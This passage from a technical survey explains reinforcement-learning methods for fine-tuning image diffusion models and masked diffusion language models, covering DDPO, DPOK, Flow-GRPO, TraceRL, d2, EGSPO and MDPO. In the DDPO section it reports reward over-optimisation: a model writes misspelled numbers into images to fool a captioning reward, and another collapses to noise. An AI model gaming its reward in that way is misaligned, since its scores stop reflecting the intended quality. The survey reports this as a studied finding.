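$$\log r_t(\theta) = \frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The ratio exceeds 1 if the update has moved the mean closer to the image that the sampler drew. For a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, an old mean of 0 and a draw of 0.5, a new mean of 0.1 gives a log-ratio of $(0.25 - 0.16)/2 = 0.045$, so the draw has become 4.6% more likely.

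Clipping works as it does for tokens, with one ratio per denoising step:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\Big(r_t(\theta)\,A,\;\; \text{clip}\big(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,A\Big)\right]$$

All denoising steps of an image have the same advantage $A$. DDPO calculates it by taking the image's reward, subtracting a running average of the rewards for that prompt, and dividing by their running standard deviation, so it needs no value network. In the experiments, each iteration generated 256 images with 50 steps each and made four updates.

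Scoring a rollout takes 50 runs of the network, one for each step, whereas a chat model needs only one. Classifier-free guidance, which most image generators use, doubles this number because it combines a prediction that uses the prompt with one that doesn't. Black and colleagues found that they had to train on the combined prediction, because performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round when they trained only the prediction that uses the prompt.

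### Thousands of coordinates in one ratio

Each denoising step changes every coordinate of the image at once. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model for DDPO, works on a compressed version of a 512 × 512 image, which has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 coordinates. Suppose an update shifts the mean of each coordinate by 0.001 standard deviations, in directions unrelated to the sampler's noise. The log-ratio summed over all coordinates then has a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{16{,}384} \approx 0.13$, and about one ratio in nine would fall outside the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2. If each shift were 0.01 standard deviations instead, the standard deviation of the log-ratio would be 1.3 and typical ratios would lie between 0.12 and 1.6.

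Black and colleagues report that they needed a very small clip range and used $\epsilon = 0.0001$ throughout. Their paper doesn't specify whether to sum or average the coordinates' log-ratios, but Black's public PyTorch implementation averages them. If the log-ratios were summed, shifts of less than a millionth of a standard deviation per coordinate would reach the limit. With averaging, the limit corresponds to a summed log-ratio of $16{,}384 \times 0.0001 \approx 1.6$, so the whole step can become about five times as probable before clipping starts.

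Averaging the log-ratios over coordinates is the same operation as taking the root in GSPO, which averages over tokens, and it makes the importance weighting inexact in the same way. It also makes the suitable clip range depend on image size, so a value that works at one resolution may be too loose or too strict at another.

### Rewards and results

DDPO treats the reward as a black box, and the experiments used four different ones:

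- **Compressibility** favours images that take up little space as JPEG files.
- **Incompressibility** favours images that take up a lot of space.
- **Aesthetic quality** is the output of a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings.
- **Prompt alignment** uses the vision-language model LLaVA, which describes the image, and an automatic measure of how well the description covers the prompt.

Only the aesthetic reward comes from human judgements of images, so only that experiment is RLHF in the usual sense.

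DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than RWR on the first three tasks for the same number of scored images. Part of the reason could be that DDPO trained on fresher data, since it collected 256 images per iteration and RWR collected 10,000. Black and colleagues tested this by varying how often RWR collected new images. Collecting more often helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR never matched DDPO. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact probabilities, because DDPO also lowers the probability of bad images, while RWR's weights are never negative and so it can only imitate good ones. Later methods again treat the finished image as the action, but with better estimates of its likelihood.

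For prompt alignment, the prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never succeeded at that prompt, so training on it alone would have produced no useful reward. Its images for that prompt improved because training on the other prompts carried over. The improvement also carried over to animals outside the training set and to new activities such as taking an exam. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although this wasn't part of the reward. The researchers suggest that this happened because pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons in the original training data, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

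The models also over-optimised their rewards. Training for incompressibility eventually produced pure noise, which is hard to compress but no longer depicts anything. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the image. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA accepted as six. For their example images, Black and colleagues chose by eye the last checkpoint before quality declined. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) considers visual models more prone to such exploitation than language models.

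### DPOK and a KL penalty for each step

For images, the KL penalty used in RLHF would have to compare the distributions of finished pictures, which again requires the intractable likelihood. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed at the same time as DDPO, replace it with an upper bound:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

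Each term on the right is the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance. Their sum is the divergence between whole trajectories. This is at least as large as the divergence between the final images, because different trajectories can lead to the same image. The penalty therefore also discourages some changes that don't affect the final image. To save computation, DPOK leaves out the part of the gradient that describes how early steps affect later penalties.

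Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, a reward model for human preferences, using a separate copy for each of four prompts. Eight human raters preferred the results to those of supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty, both for image quality and for how well the images matched the prompt. The evidence for the penalty comes from a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", where some images trained without it had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

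They also trained on 183 DrawBench prompts at once, which raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 and left the aesthetic score almost the same (5.31 before and 5.35 after).

Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on the four DPOK prompts without a KL penalty and got higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores for all four. Their learning rate and other settings also differed, so this doesn't show that the penalty is unnecessary. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images.

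### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching. In its common form, training mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $t$ now runs continuously from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. The network learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, and the sampler uses this prediction to move backwards from noise to a picture.

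This sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. From a given noisy image, the old model can reach only one next image, and an updated model would reach a slightly different one. The updated model therefore gives the stored image zero probability, which makes the ratio useless for training. The sampler also can't produce different continuations from the same noisy image. Older diffusion models have the same problems when run with a deterministic sampler.

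Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by adding noise. For a step of length $h$, their update is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. Compared with the deterministic rule, each step removes a little more of the estimated noise and adds new noise to make up for it. With very small steps, the images at every noise level have the same distribution as before. Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so the DDPO ratio applies. The advantage comes from GRPO, with 24 images per prompt in the experiments.

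Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and found that learning was slow with $a = 0.1$ and fastest with $a$ around 0.7. Much larger values of $a$ degraded the images until every reward was zero.

They also used only 10 steps per image in training, compared with 40 in testing, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images had blurred details and colour shifts. GRPO can still learn from them because it compares images only within a group, where all the images have similar defects.

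Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three rewards, starting from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check the number, colours and positions of objects. The second measures whether text in the image is spelled correctly, and the third, PickScore, is a learned model of human preferences. The table also shows DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, on which the original model scored 4.07.

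| Reward in training | Task score before | KL penalty | Task score after | Image quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | no | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | no | 0.93 | 3.66 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | no | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

Some of what the model learned generalised to larger numbers of objects. After training on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

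With the KL penalty, the model reached nearly the same task scores and kept its image quality, though it needed longer training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early, in contrast to what Gao and colleagues found for language models. The results may differ because the rewards measure different things. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores both measured the quality of an answer. GenEval's object detector is largely insensitive to image quality, so a penalty can preserve that quality without working against the reward.

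*DanceGRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to both diffusion and flow models, and to video as well as images. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), it works with several base models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and with rewards for aesthetics, prompt alignment and motion. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) cites improvements of up to 181% over baselines, on benchmarks that include the preference score HPS-v2.1. Such percentages are hard to interpret, because the zero point of a learned preference score is usually arbitrary.

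The objective has changed little since DDPO. *AdaGRPO* (2026), for example, still clips one ratio and adds a KL penalty at each denoising step.

### One reward for every step

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every denoising step in an image's generation the same advantage, as GRPO does with tokens. If one step places the objects correctly and a later one smudges a face, training makes both more probable when the image scores above average. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three main obstacles to practical use: unstable training under such sparse rewards, fragile reward design, and the difficulty of exploring so many possible images.

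A value network can also help. Fan and colleagues trained one to predict the final reward from a noisy image, and subtracted its prediction from the actual reward at each step. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, and it sped up training on many prompts. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) aim to give individual steps separate credit within GRPO.

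Another approach is to train on fewer steps. MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast add noise only within a short window of the trajectory, use the deterministic rule elsewhere, and update the model only on the noisy steps. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) applies this to a model that cleans up speech recordings. The reward still comes at the end, but it applies to fewer actions, and training takes less computation.

### Ratios at different noise levels

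A single clip range doesn't have the same effect at every step. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the KL divergence between the old and new policies for a step of length $h$ simplifies to

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\;\|v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1/9 at $t = 0.9$, when the image is mostly noise, and 9 at $t = 0.1$, when it is nearly finished. The same change in the predicted velocity therefore gives a KL divergence 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The spread of the log-ratio grows with the square root of the divergence, so it is 9 times as large.

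If an update changes the velocity by similar amounts at all noise levels, clipping will mostly affect the late steps, which fill in details. The early steps, which determine the composition, can change much more before they are clipped. The penalty for departing from the reference model is scaled by the same factor, so it is also weakest at the early steps. Training on only a short window of steps avoids the most extreme differences, as would a clip range that varies with the noise level.

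*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) uses deterministic trajectories instead of the noisy sampler. It interprets the existing methods as learning from distances between images, consistent with the squared distances in the DDPO ratio, and applies this idea to the deterministic trajectories. DiffusionNFT trains the velocity prediction without any probability ratio.

### Noisy training and deterministic use

Users generally run the finished model with a deterministic sampler, because it is faster and more consistent. Before reinforcement learning, the choice of sampler makes little difference to the distribution of images, provided there are enough steps. The noisy sampler's extra noise and extra denoising cancel out as long as the network's noise estimates are right for the images it receives at each noise level. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the noisy sampler's final images, so training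 doesn't preserve this balance at the intermediate steps.

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting gap in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. They trained models with DDPO at several noise levels $\eta$ (1.0 is standard for a diffusion model) and tested each with both samplers. The table shows ImageReward scores after training on ImageReward. The original model scored 0.32.

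| Noise in training, η | Deterministic sampler | Noisy sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The deterministic sampler loses some of the reward but keeps most of the improvement. Slightly more noise than usual gave the best deterministic results here, although it also widened the gap. Runs trained on PickScore showed a similar pattern, with smaller differences between noise levels.

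Sheng and colleagues also prove that the gap is bounded. In simple cases with Gaussian data, the gap shrinks towards zero as the denoising process gets longer. For general models, the bound grows with the square of the noise level once $\eta$ exceeds 1, so it is weaker at the noise levels that help exploration.

### Loss of diversity

When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality didn't decline, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. The penalty prevented this. Some loss of diversity is expected without a penalty, because the best possible policy always produces the highest-scoring image for a prompt.

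In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) observed the same effect with DDPO on a model that generates faces. Training raised the average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new images clustered tightly around the best-scoring image of the original model. To find out which steps were responsible, the researchers started generation with the trained model and switched to the original one partway through. Changes in the early, noisiest steps had the greatest effect on the final images.

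Their method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning, therefore applies DDPO only to the later steps. It takes a finished image, adds noise up to an intermediate level, and generates several continuations from there. The overall structure comes from the starting image, so training mainly changes finer features. Barceló and colleagues report that this preserved more diversity than DDPO without lowering the average reward.

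They tested it on compressibility, incompressibility and aesthetic quality, which a model can improve by changing textures and details. Training only the later steps would probably help much less with a reward such as GenEval, because getting the number or position of objects right requires changes to the composition. *FlowSE-GRPO* instead trains only the early steps. This is less risky for cleaning up speech, where the output should match one particular recording and variety has little value.

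## Treating each denoising step as an action in text models

DDPO avoids the intractable likelihood of a finished image by using the probabilities of the denoising steps that led to it. The same approach works for masked diffusion language models. At each step, the sampler draws tokens for some of the masked positions independently, so the probability of a step is the product of these tokens' probabilities. Multiplying over the steps gives the probability of the whole trajectory $\tau$:

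$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \prod_{\ell \in \sigma_k} p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{\sigma_{<k}})$$

As before, $\sigma_k$ is the set of positions filled at step $k$, and $x^{\sigma_{<k}}$ denotes the tokens already visible by then. In the earlier example, the sampler filled in "She" and "books" first and then "sells" and "old", with a total probability of 0.030. Suppose an update changes the four probabilities as follows:

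| Step | Token | Old probability | New probability | Token ratio | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.045 |
| 1 | books | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 | |
| 2 | sells | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 | old | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.90 | |

The trajectory is now 1.22 times as probable as before. Most methods clip one ratio per token, as PPO does for chat models. With a positive advantage and an upper limit of 1.2, "sells" would contribute nothing to the next update under those methods, because its ratio is above the limit. Kunde and colleagues use one ratio per step, and both steps are still within the limit, so all four tokens would contribute.

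### The choice of positions

An image model changes every pixel at every step, but a text sampler chooses which positions to fill as well as which tokens to put there. The choice of positions is part of the policy, but the formula above leaves it out. Under the usual confidence rule, the sampler fills the most confident positions with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. This choice provides no gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the ranking the same. If an update does change which positions the sampler fills, the new policy can no longer produce the stored trajectory, and the exact ratio is 0.

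Most methods therefore treat the positions as fixed. Kunde and colleagues defend this by pointing out that raising a token's probability also makes the sampler more likely to choose its position in future.

*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* shows that this indirect effect isn't always enough. Its counterexample has two positions and two tokens, "a" and "b", and the reward is 1 if the first position contains "a". Suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 0.9 at the first position if the sampler fills that position first, but only 0.6 if it fills it second. The order then affects the reward, and the order depends on the network's confidence about the second position. The token at the second position doesn't affect the reward, so on average the token gradient leaves that confidence unchanged.

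If the sampler in this example picks positions at random with a moderate preference for confident ones, lowering the confidence at the second position from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces the chance that it starts there from 52% to 31%. This raises the average reward from 0.74 to 0.81, an improvement that following the token gradient can't produce.

The mask-aware method makes the choice of positions random so that it has a usable probability. The sampler draws a token for every masked position and then picks positions one at a time, with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Here $p$ is the probability of the drawn token, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. If the four drawn tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and $T = 0.5$, the weights are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16. The sampler picks the first position with a probability of $0.25/0.51 = 49\%$ and then the fourth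 with a probability of $0.16/0.26 = 62\%$, or 30% for both. The policy gradient then has two terms for each step:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(c,x) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\sigma_k \mid x^{\sigma_{<k}})}_{\text{positions}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\ell \in \sigma_k} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{\sigma_{<k}})}_{\text{tokens}}\Big)\right]$$

Both terms come from the same network outputs, so the position term needs no extra passes. The method clips the position and token ratios separately.

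### One pass for every step

At each update, a chat model needs one forward pass to rescore a stored answer. In a model such as LLaDA, every position attends to every other position, including the masks. Each partly masked text therefore needs its own pass, and an answer generated in 256 steps takes 256 passes to replay. Four updates on a group of eight answers would take 8,192 passes, compared with 32 for a chat model. Training can process the stored states one at a time, so replaying them mainly increases training time rather than memory use.

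DDPO also replays every step, but Kunde and colleagues note that image models are much smaller than language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Full replay greatly slows the training of DCoLT, an earlier text method that trains a separate module to choose positions. In the mask-aware experiments, DCoLT completed 48 updates per hour with full replay and 280 with an approximation that merges steps.

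Generating text in fewer steps also reduces the computation needed for replay. CJ-GRPO trains on trajectories generated with fewer decoding steps, and *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* lists it among the methods that use reinforcement learning to speed up parallel generation.

### Merging steps

*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TraceRL, which merges every $s$ neighbouring steps into a group. With $s = 8$, a trajectory of 256 steps takes 32 passes. The network scores all tokens filled within a group from the text at the start of that group. If we merge the two steps of the example, it scores "sells" and "old" from four masks instead of from "She □ □ books". It might then give "sells" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6. The ratio would then compare the old and new versions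 of a prediction that the sampler never used.

Wang, Turok and colleagues (2026), in *d2*, use the same approximation under the name StepMerge. They divide a trajectory of $K$ steps into $N$ equal segments and prove a limit on the KL divergence between the full and the merged trajectory distributions:

$$D_N \le L \log\left(\frac{K}{N} + 1\right) + L\,\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the predictions can change within a segment. The bound gets smaller as $N$ grows, but it is very loose. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and 16 segments, the first term alone is 562 nats, and without merging ($N = K$) it is still 177. In the same paper, LLaDA's tokens had an average log-probability of −0.128, which would add up to only −33 for an answer of that length.

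The experiments are more useful for choosing $N$. The measured divergence fell steadily as $N$ increased. On Sudoku, 16 segments worked about as well as 32 or 64 with much less computation. Training with very few segments didn't reliably reach competitive accuracy.

*d2* also includes an exact method, AnyOrder, which needs only one pass. It gives the network the finished text followed by an equally long row of masks. Each mask can attend only to itself and to the tokens the sampler filled in earlier, so the network scores every token with the right context. This works only if the model used the same restricted attention during generation. Applied to ordinary LLaDA, AnyOrder gave an average log-probability of −3.051 instead of −0.128, or a typical token probability of 5% instead of 88%.

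Some newer models are trained for this kind of attention. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model adapted in this way, AnyOrder raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62% to 67%. Diffu-GRPO, which scores all tokens from a fully masked answer, reached 63% with the same amount of computation.

### Training on the most uncertain steps

Kunde and colleagues keep individual steps intact but train on only a few of them. Their method, entropy-guided stepwise policy optimisation (EGSPO), selects the steps where the network's predictions have the highest entropy. Reinforcing a token that already has a probability of 0.99 has little effect, because the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the derivative is 0.5.

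They prove that the error from leaving out steps is at most a constant times the total entropy of those steps. Choosing the highest-entropy steps therefore minimises this bound, though not necessarily the error itself. The entropies come from the original generation, so selecting the steps requires no extra passes. In the experiments, this selection learned faster than evenly spaced or random steps. The selected steps were spread across the trajectory but somewhat more concentrated in the middle, where part of the answer was in place but several continuations were still plausible.

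The best number of steps depends on the computing budget. Kunde and colleagues trained LLaDA on GSM8K for 48 hours on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. With 4, 8 and 16 steps per answer, accuracy on 256-token answers was 83.4%, 86.0% and 83.4% respectively. The 16-step run completed only about 2,400 updates in that time, compared with 3,600 for the 8-step run.

The mask-aware method combines merging and selection. It divides each trajectory into 32 segments and trains on 12 of them. On GSM8K answers of 128 tokens, training on one segment instead of 12 lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 78.0%.

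| Method | Passes per answer | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay of 256 steps | 256 | nothing |
| TraceRL, merging 8 steps | 32 | the context of each token |
| d2, StepMerge | 16 | the context of each token |
| d2, AnyOrder | 1, at double length | nothing, but it needs a suitable model |
| EGSPO | 8 | the gradient, by leaving out steps |
| Mask-aware gradients | 12 | both the context and the gradient |

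### Results on LLaDA

The three most comparable papers all trained LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter instruction model with automatic checks as rewards. The table shows the best accuracy across answer lengths, before and after training.

| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d2, StepMerge | 11.8 → 91.9 | 19.9 → 56.6 | 75.7 → 85.0 | 35.4 → 41.6 |
| EGSPO | 11.7 → 93.6 | 20.7 → 82.4 | 78.2 → 86.1 | 36.2 → 39.0 |
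| EGSPO with step advantages | 11.7 → 94.3 | 20.7 → 85.2 | 78.2 → 85.0 | 36.2 → 41.6 |
| Mask-aware gradients | 27.7 → 96.2 | 18.8 → 71.4 | 79.8 → 87.1 | 34.6 → 44.2 |

The gains on the two puzzles are much larger than those on mathematics. The Sudoku scores aren't fully comparable, because the mask-aware experiments put three solved examples in the prompt and the other two papers used none. The starting scores for the other tasks also differ slightly between papers.

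The effect of the position term is clearer because the mask-aware experiments include an otherwise identical version without it. For answers of 256 tokens, the term raised accuracy from 83.3% to 85.9% on GSM8K and from 39.1% to 42.2% on MATH500. It added about 3 points on each of the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Final GSM8K accuracy varied by no more than 0.2 points across three random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

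### Rewards along the trajectory

TraceRL can use a value network, itself a diffusion model, to give tokens different advantages. The network takes the partly masked text before each step as input and predicts a value for every token that the step fills in. Averaging these predictions gives one value per step, and generalised advantage estimation then runs over steps instead of tokens. The default settings are $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, so each token's advantage is the final reward minus its predicted value. The value network made training fluctuate less for a 4-billion-parameter model, but it requires training a second network.

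Diffusion models also offer a signal that takes less compute. At every step, the network predicts all the missing tokens, so an automatic check can score a complete draft. The version of EGSPO with step advantages uses the draft's reward as a baseline. If the draft before a step is wrong but the final answer is right, that step gets extra credit. Kunde and colleagues expected step advantages to help most when each step settles part of the solution, as in Sudoku. In mathematics, the draft's answer may depend on reasoning that is still masked. The results fit this explanation, since step advantages improved both puzzle scores but lowered the best GSM8K score.

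*MDPO* uses the drafts because some of them are better than the final answer. When LLaDA generated answers in 256 steps without blocks, it solved 18.2% of MATH500 problems. In another 9.8%, at least one draft had a correct answer but later steps replaced it with a wrong one, a failure the paper calls over-denoising.

MDPO scores each draft by its improvement over the previous draft plus the average reward of all later drafts. Suppose four successive drafts have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means the draft contains the solution. The second draft scores $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ because its reward rises by 1 and the two later drafts have an average reward of 0.5. The last draft scores −1 because its reward falls by 1 and no drafts follow it. MDPO normalises these scores across a group of answers at the same step. Unlike *d2* and EGSPO, it trains on all the predicted tokens in a draft, including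 those the sampler masks again.

After 100 updates, MDPO raised LLaDA's accuracy on Countdown from 20.7% to 70.7%, compared with 40.1% for diffu-GRPO. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 42.8%, compared with 40.2% for diffu-GRPO. Both tests used 256 denoising steps and blocks of 128 tokens. MDPO learned quickly, but the run was too short to show how the methods would compare after longer training. MDPO trained only on the roughly 10% of problems that showed over-denoising, which worked better in most settings than using all the data.

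### Matching training to the sampler

The main argument for all these methods is that training should use the states the sampler reaches. The alternative is to mask random tokens in a finished answer and train the network to predict them. Many of these masking patterns would never occur during generation, because the sampler tends to fill high-confidence positions first and often works from left to right.

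Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this argument with supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions. They trained Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, with three kinds of masking, using the same number of tokens for each. Accuracy on MATH500 was 45.1% with random masks, 52.6% with random masks inside blocks that follow the text from left to right, and 54.4% with the model's own preferred order. Most of the gain therefore came from the left-to-right structure. For a 4-billion-parameter block diffusion model, which already has this structure, the preferred order improved accuracy by only about 1 point, from 70.4% to 71.3%.

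In reinforcement learning experiments on block diffusion models, TraceRL also learned faster than two methods based on random masks inside each block. This suggests that the order in which the model actually unmasks tokens can matter even within blocks of four tokens.

Replaying trajectories takes more computation per update, but the difference can be small if the method uses only a few passes. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* compares its method on the same hardware with SPG, which estimates likelihoods using bounds. The mask-aware method made 290 updates per hour and SPG made 360. The mask-aware method still reached SPG's final GSM8K accuracy of 78.5% in about 15 hours, compared with 18 for SPG, and went on to reach 81.0%. Generating the rollouts takes many passes with either method, which probably explains why the extra training passes slowed the mask-aware method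 so little.

The other objection is that a model trained with one sampler may do worse with another. In *MDPO*'s experiments, training only with blocks or only without them improved that kind of generation the most, but often hurt the other kind. Training with both gave more balanced results. MDPO also includes a different sampler that can re-mask earlier tokens that the network never predicted with high confidence. This sampler often helped, but switching to it after training lowered accuracy on Countdown from 71.1% to 57.4% when generating without blocks in 256 steps.

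The results are more encouraging in the mask-aware experiments, in which LLaDA was trained with blocks of 32 tokens and then tested without them. Removing the blocks reduced the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 85.9% to 63.1%, and the original model's from 77.2% to 23.9%. The training therefore improved accuracy both with and without blocks, although a developer who plans to change the sampler would still need to test the model again.

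### Replaying many blocks at once

Block diffusion reduces the compute needed for replay without merging steps. Tokens in a finished block don't change and can't attend to later blocks, so TraceRL can score the first step of every block in one pass, the second step of every block in the next, and so on. A 256-token answer in blocks of four has 64 blocks and may take up to 256 steps to generate, but at most four passes to replay. Each pass covers about twice as many tokens as a normal pass because it processes the finished text together with the partly masked blocks.

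LLaDA doesn't get this benefit even when it generates text in blocks. Its attention covers the whole answer, including the masks in later blocks, so the predictions in one block depend on the current state of all the others.

Wang, Yang and colleagues used this method to train SDAR models with blocks of four tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70.2% to 75.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 74.3% to 78.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the larger model improved from 18.5% to 25.9%. Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters, scored 74.0% on MATH500 and 26.9% on LiveCodeBench.

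Small blocks limit how many tokens the model can generate at once, so the researchers also used TraceRL to increase the block size. With the faster sampler, which fills every position where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, switching the 4-billion-parameter model from blocks of four to blocks of eight lowered its MATH500 accuracy from 67.4% to 60.2%. After 100 training steps, accuracy with blocks of eight was 67.7%. *T* (2026) builds on TraceRL to enlarge the blocks progressively.

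Replaying larger blocks doesn't necessarily take more compute, because the number of passes depends on the largest number of steps in any block. A sampler that fills many tokens at once keeps that number low. Training can also lower it, since a more confident model has more positions above the threshold. After TraceRL, the 4-billion-parameter model filled an average of 2.63 tokens per step on MATH500, up from 2.28.

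## Estimating token probabilities in one or two passes

Replaying a denoising trajectory takes many network passes, even when the method merges or skips some steps. An approach that needs less compute keeps GRPO's objective, with one clipped ratio per token, but estimates the token probabilities in one or two passes instead of computing them exactly. These estimates are rough because the network's input lacks some of the text that was visible when the sampler filled each position.

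### Masking the whole answer

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, introduced the simplest version, diffu-GRPO. The model generates a group of answers with its usual sampler, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. An update then has four steps:

1. Training replaces every token of the answer with a mask and hides each token of the prompt with a small probability.
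2. The network runs once on this input and predicts a distribution for every position. The probability it gives to the token that the answer actually contains serves as that token's probability.
3. The old policy processes the same masked input, which provides the denominators of the ratios.
4. The objective clips each token's ratio as usual and adds a KL penalty calculated from the same kind of estimate.

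The ratio for token $\ell$ is therefore

$$r_\ell(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x^\ell \mid c', \square \cdots \square)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^\ell \mid c', \square \cdots \square)}$$

where $c'$ is the partly hidden prompt and the squares are the masks. The current policy needs one pass per answer for each update, as a chat model does. The old policy needs one more pass for each new prompt mask.

Both policies have to be evaluated with the same masks. Suppose the network gives a token a probability of 0.5 with one mask and 0.9 with another. If the two policies were evaluated with different masks, the ratio could be 1.8 before any update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also uses the same masks when it estimates the ELBO under two policies.

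Every update draws a new prompt mask, so the network gets a slightly different version of the same example. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues found that this allowed 12 or even 24 updates on the same answers, which saves time because generation is slow. Çağatan and colleagues found that autoregressive models collapsed under similar reuse, although the settings were different. On GSM8K, hiding 10% or 30% of the prompt worked slightly better than hiding none. Hiding 50% or 70% made training unstable, and with 70% the reward dropped sharply after 3,000 steps.

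The experiments used LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter instruction model, with and without supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions. The table gives the best accuracy across three answer lengths.

| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 20.7 | 78.2 | 36.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.5 | 23.8 | 81.1 | 34.8 |
| diffu-GRPO | 18.4 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 39.2 |
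| Both | 22.1 | 42.2 | 82.1 | 40.2 |

diffu-GRPO alone beat the original model at every length on all four tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning did so in only 7 of the 12 cases. The scores for diffu-GRPO come from the best of several checkpoints, which flatters them a little. On programming problems, it improved MBPP by 1 to 6 points. HumanEval improved at the two shorter lengths but fell by 3 points for answers of 512 tokens.

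### What one pass gets wrong

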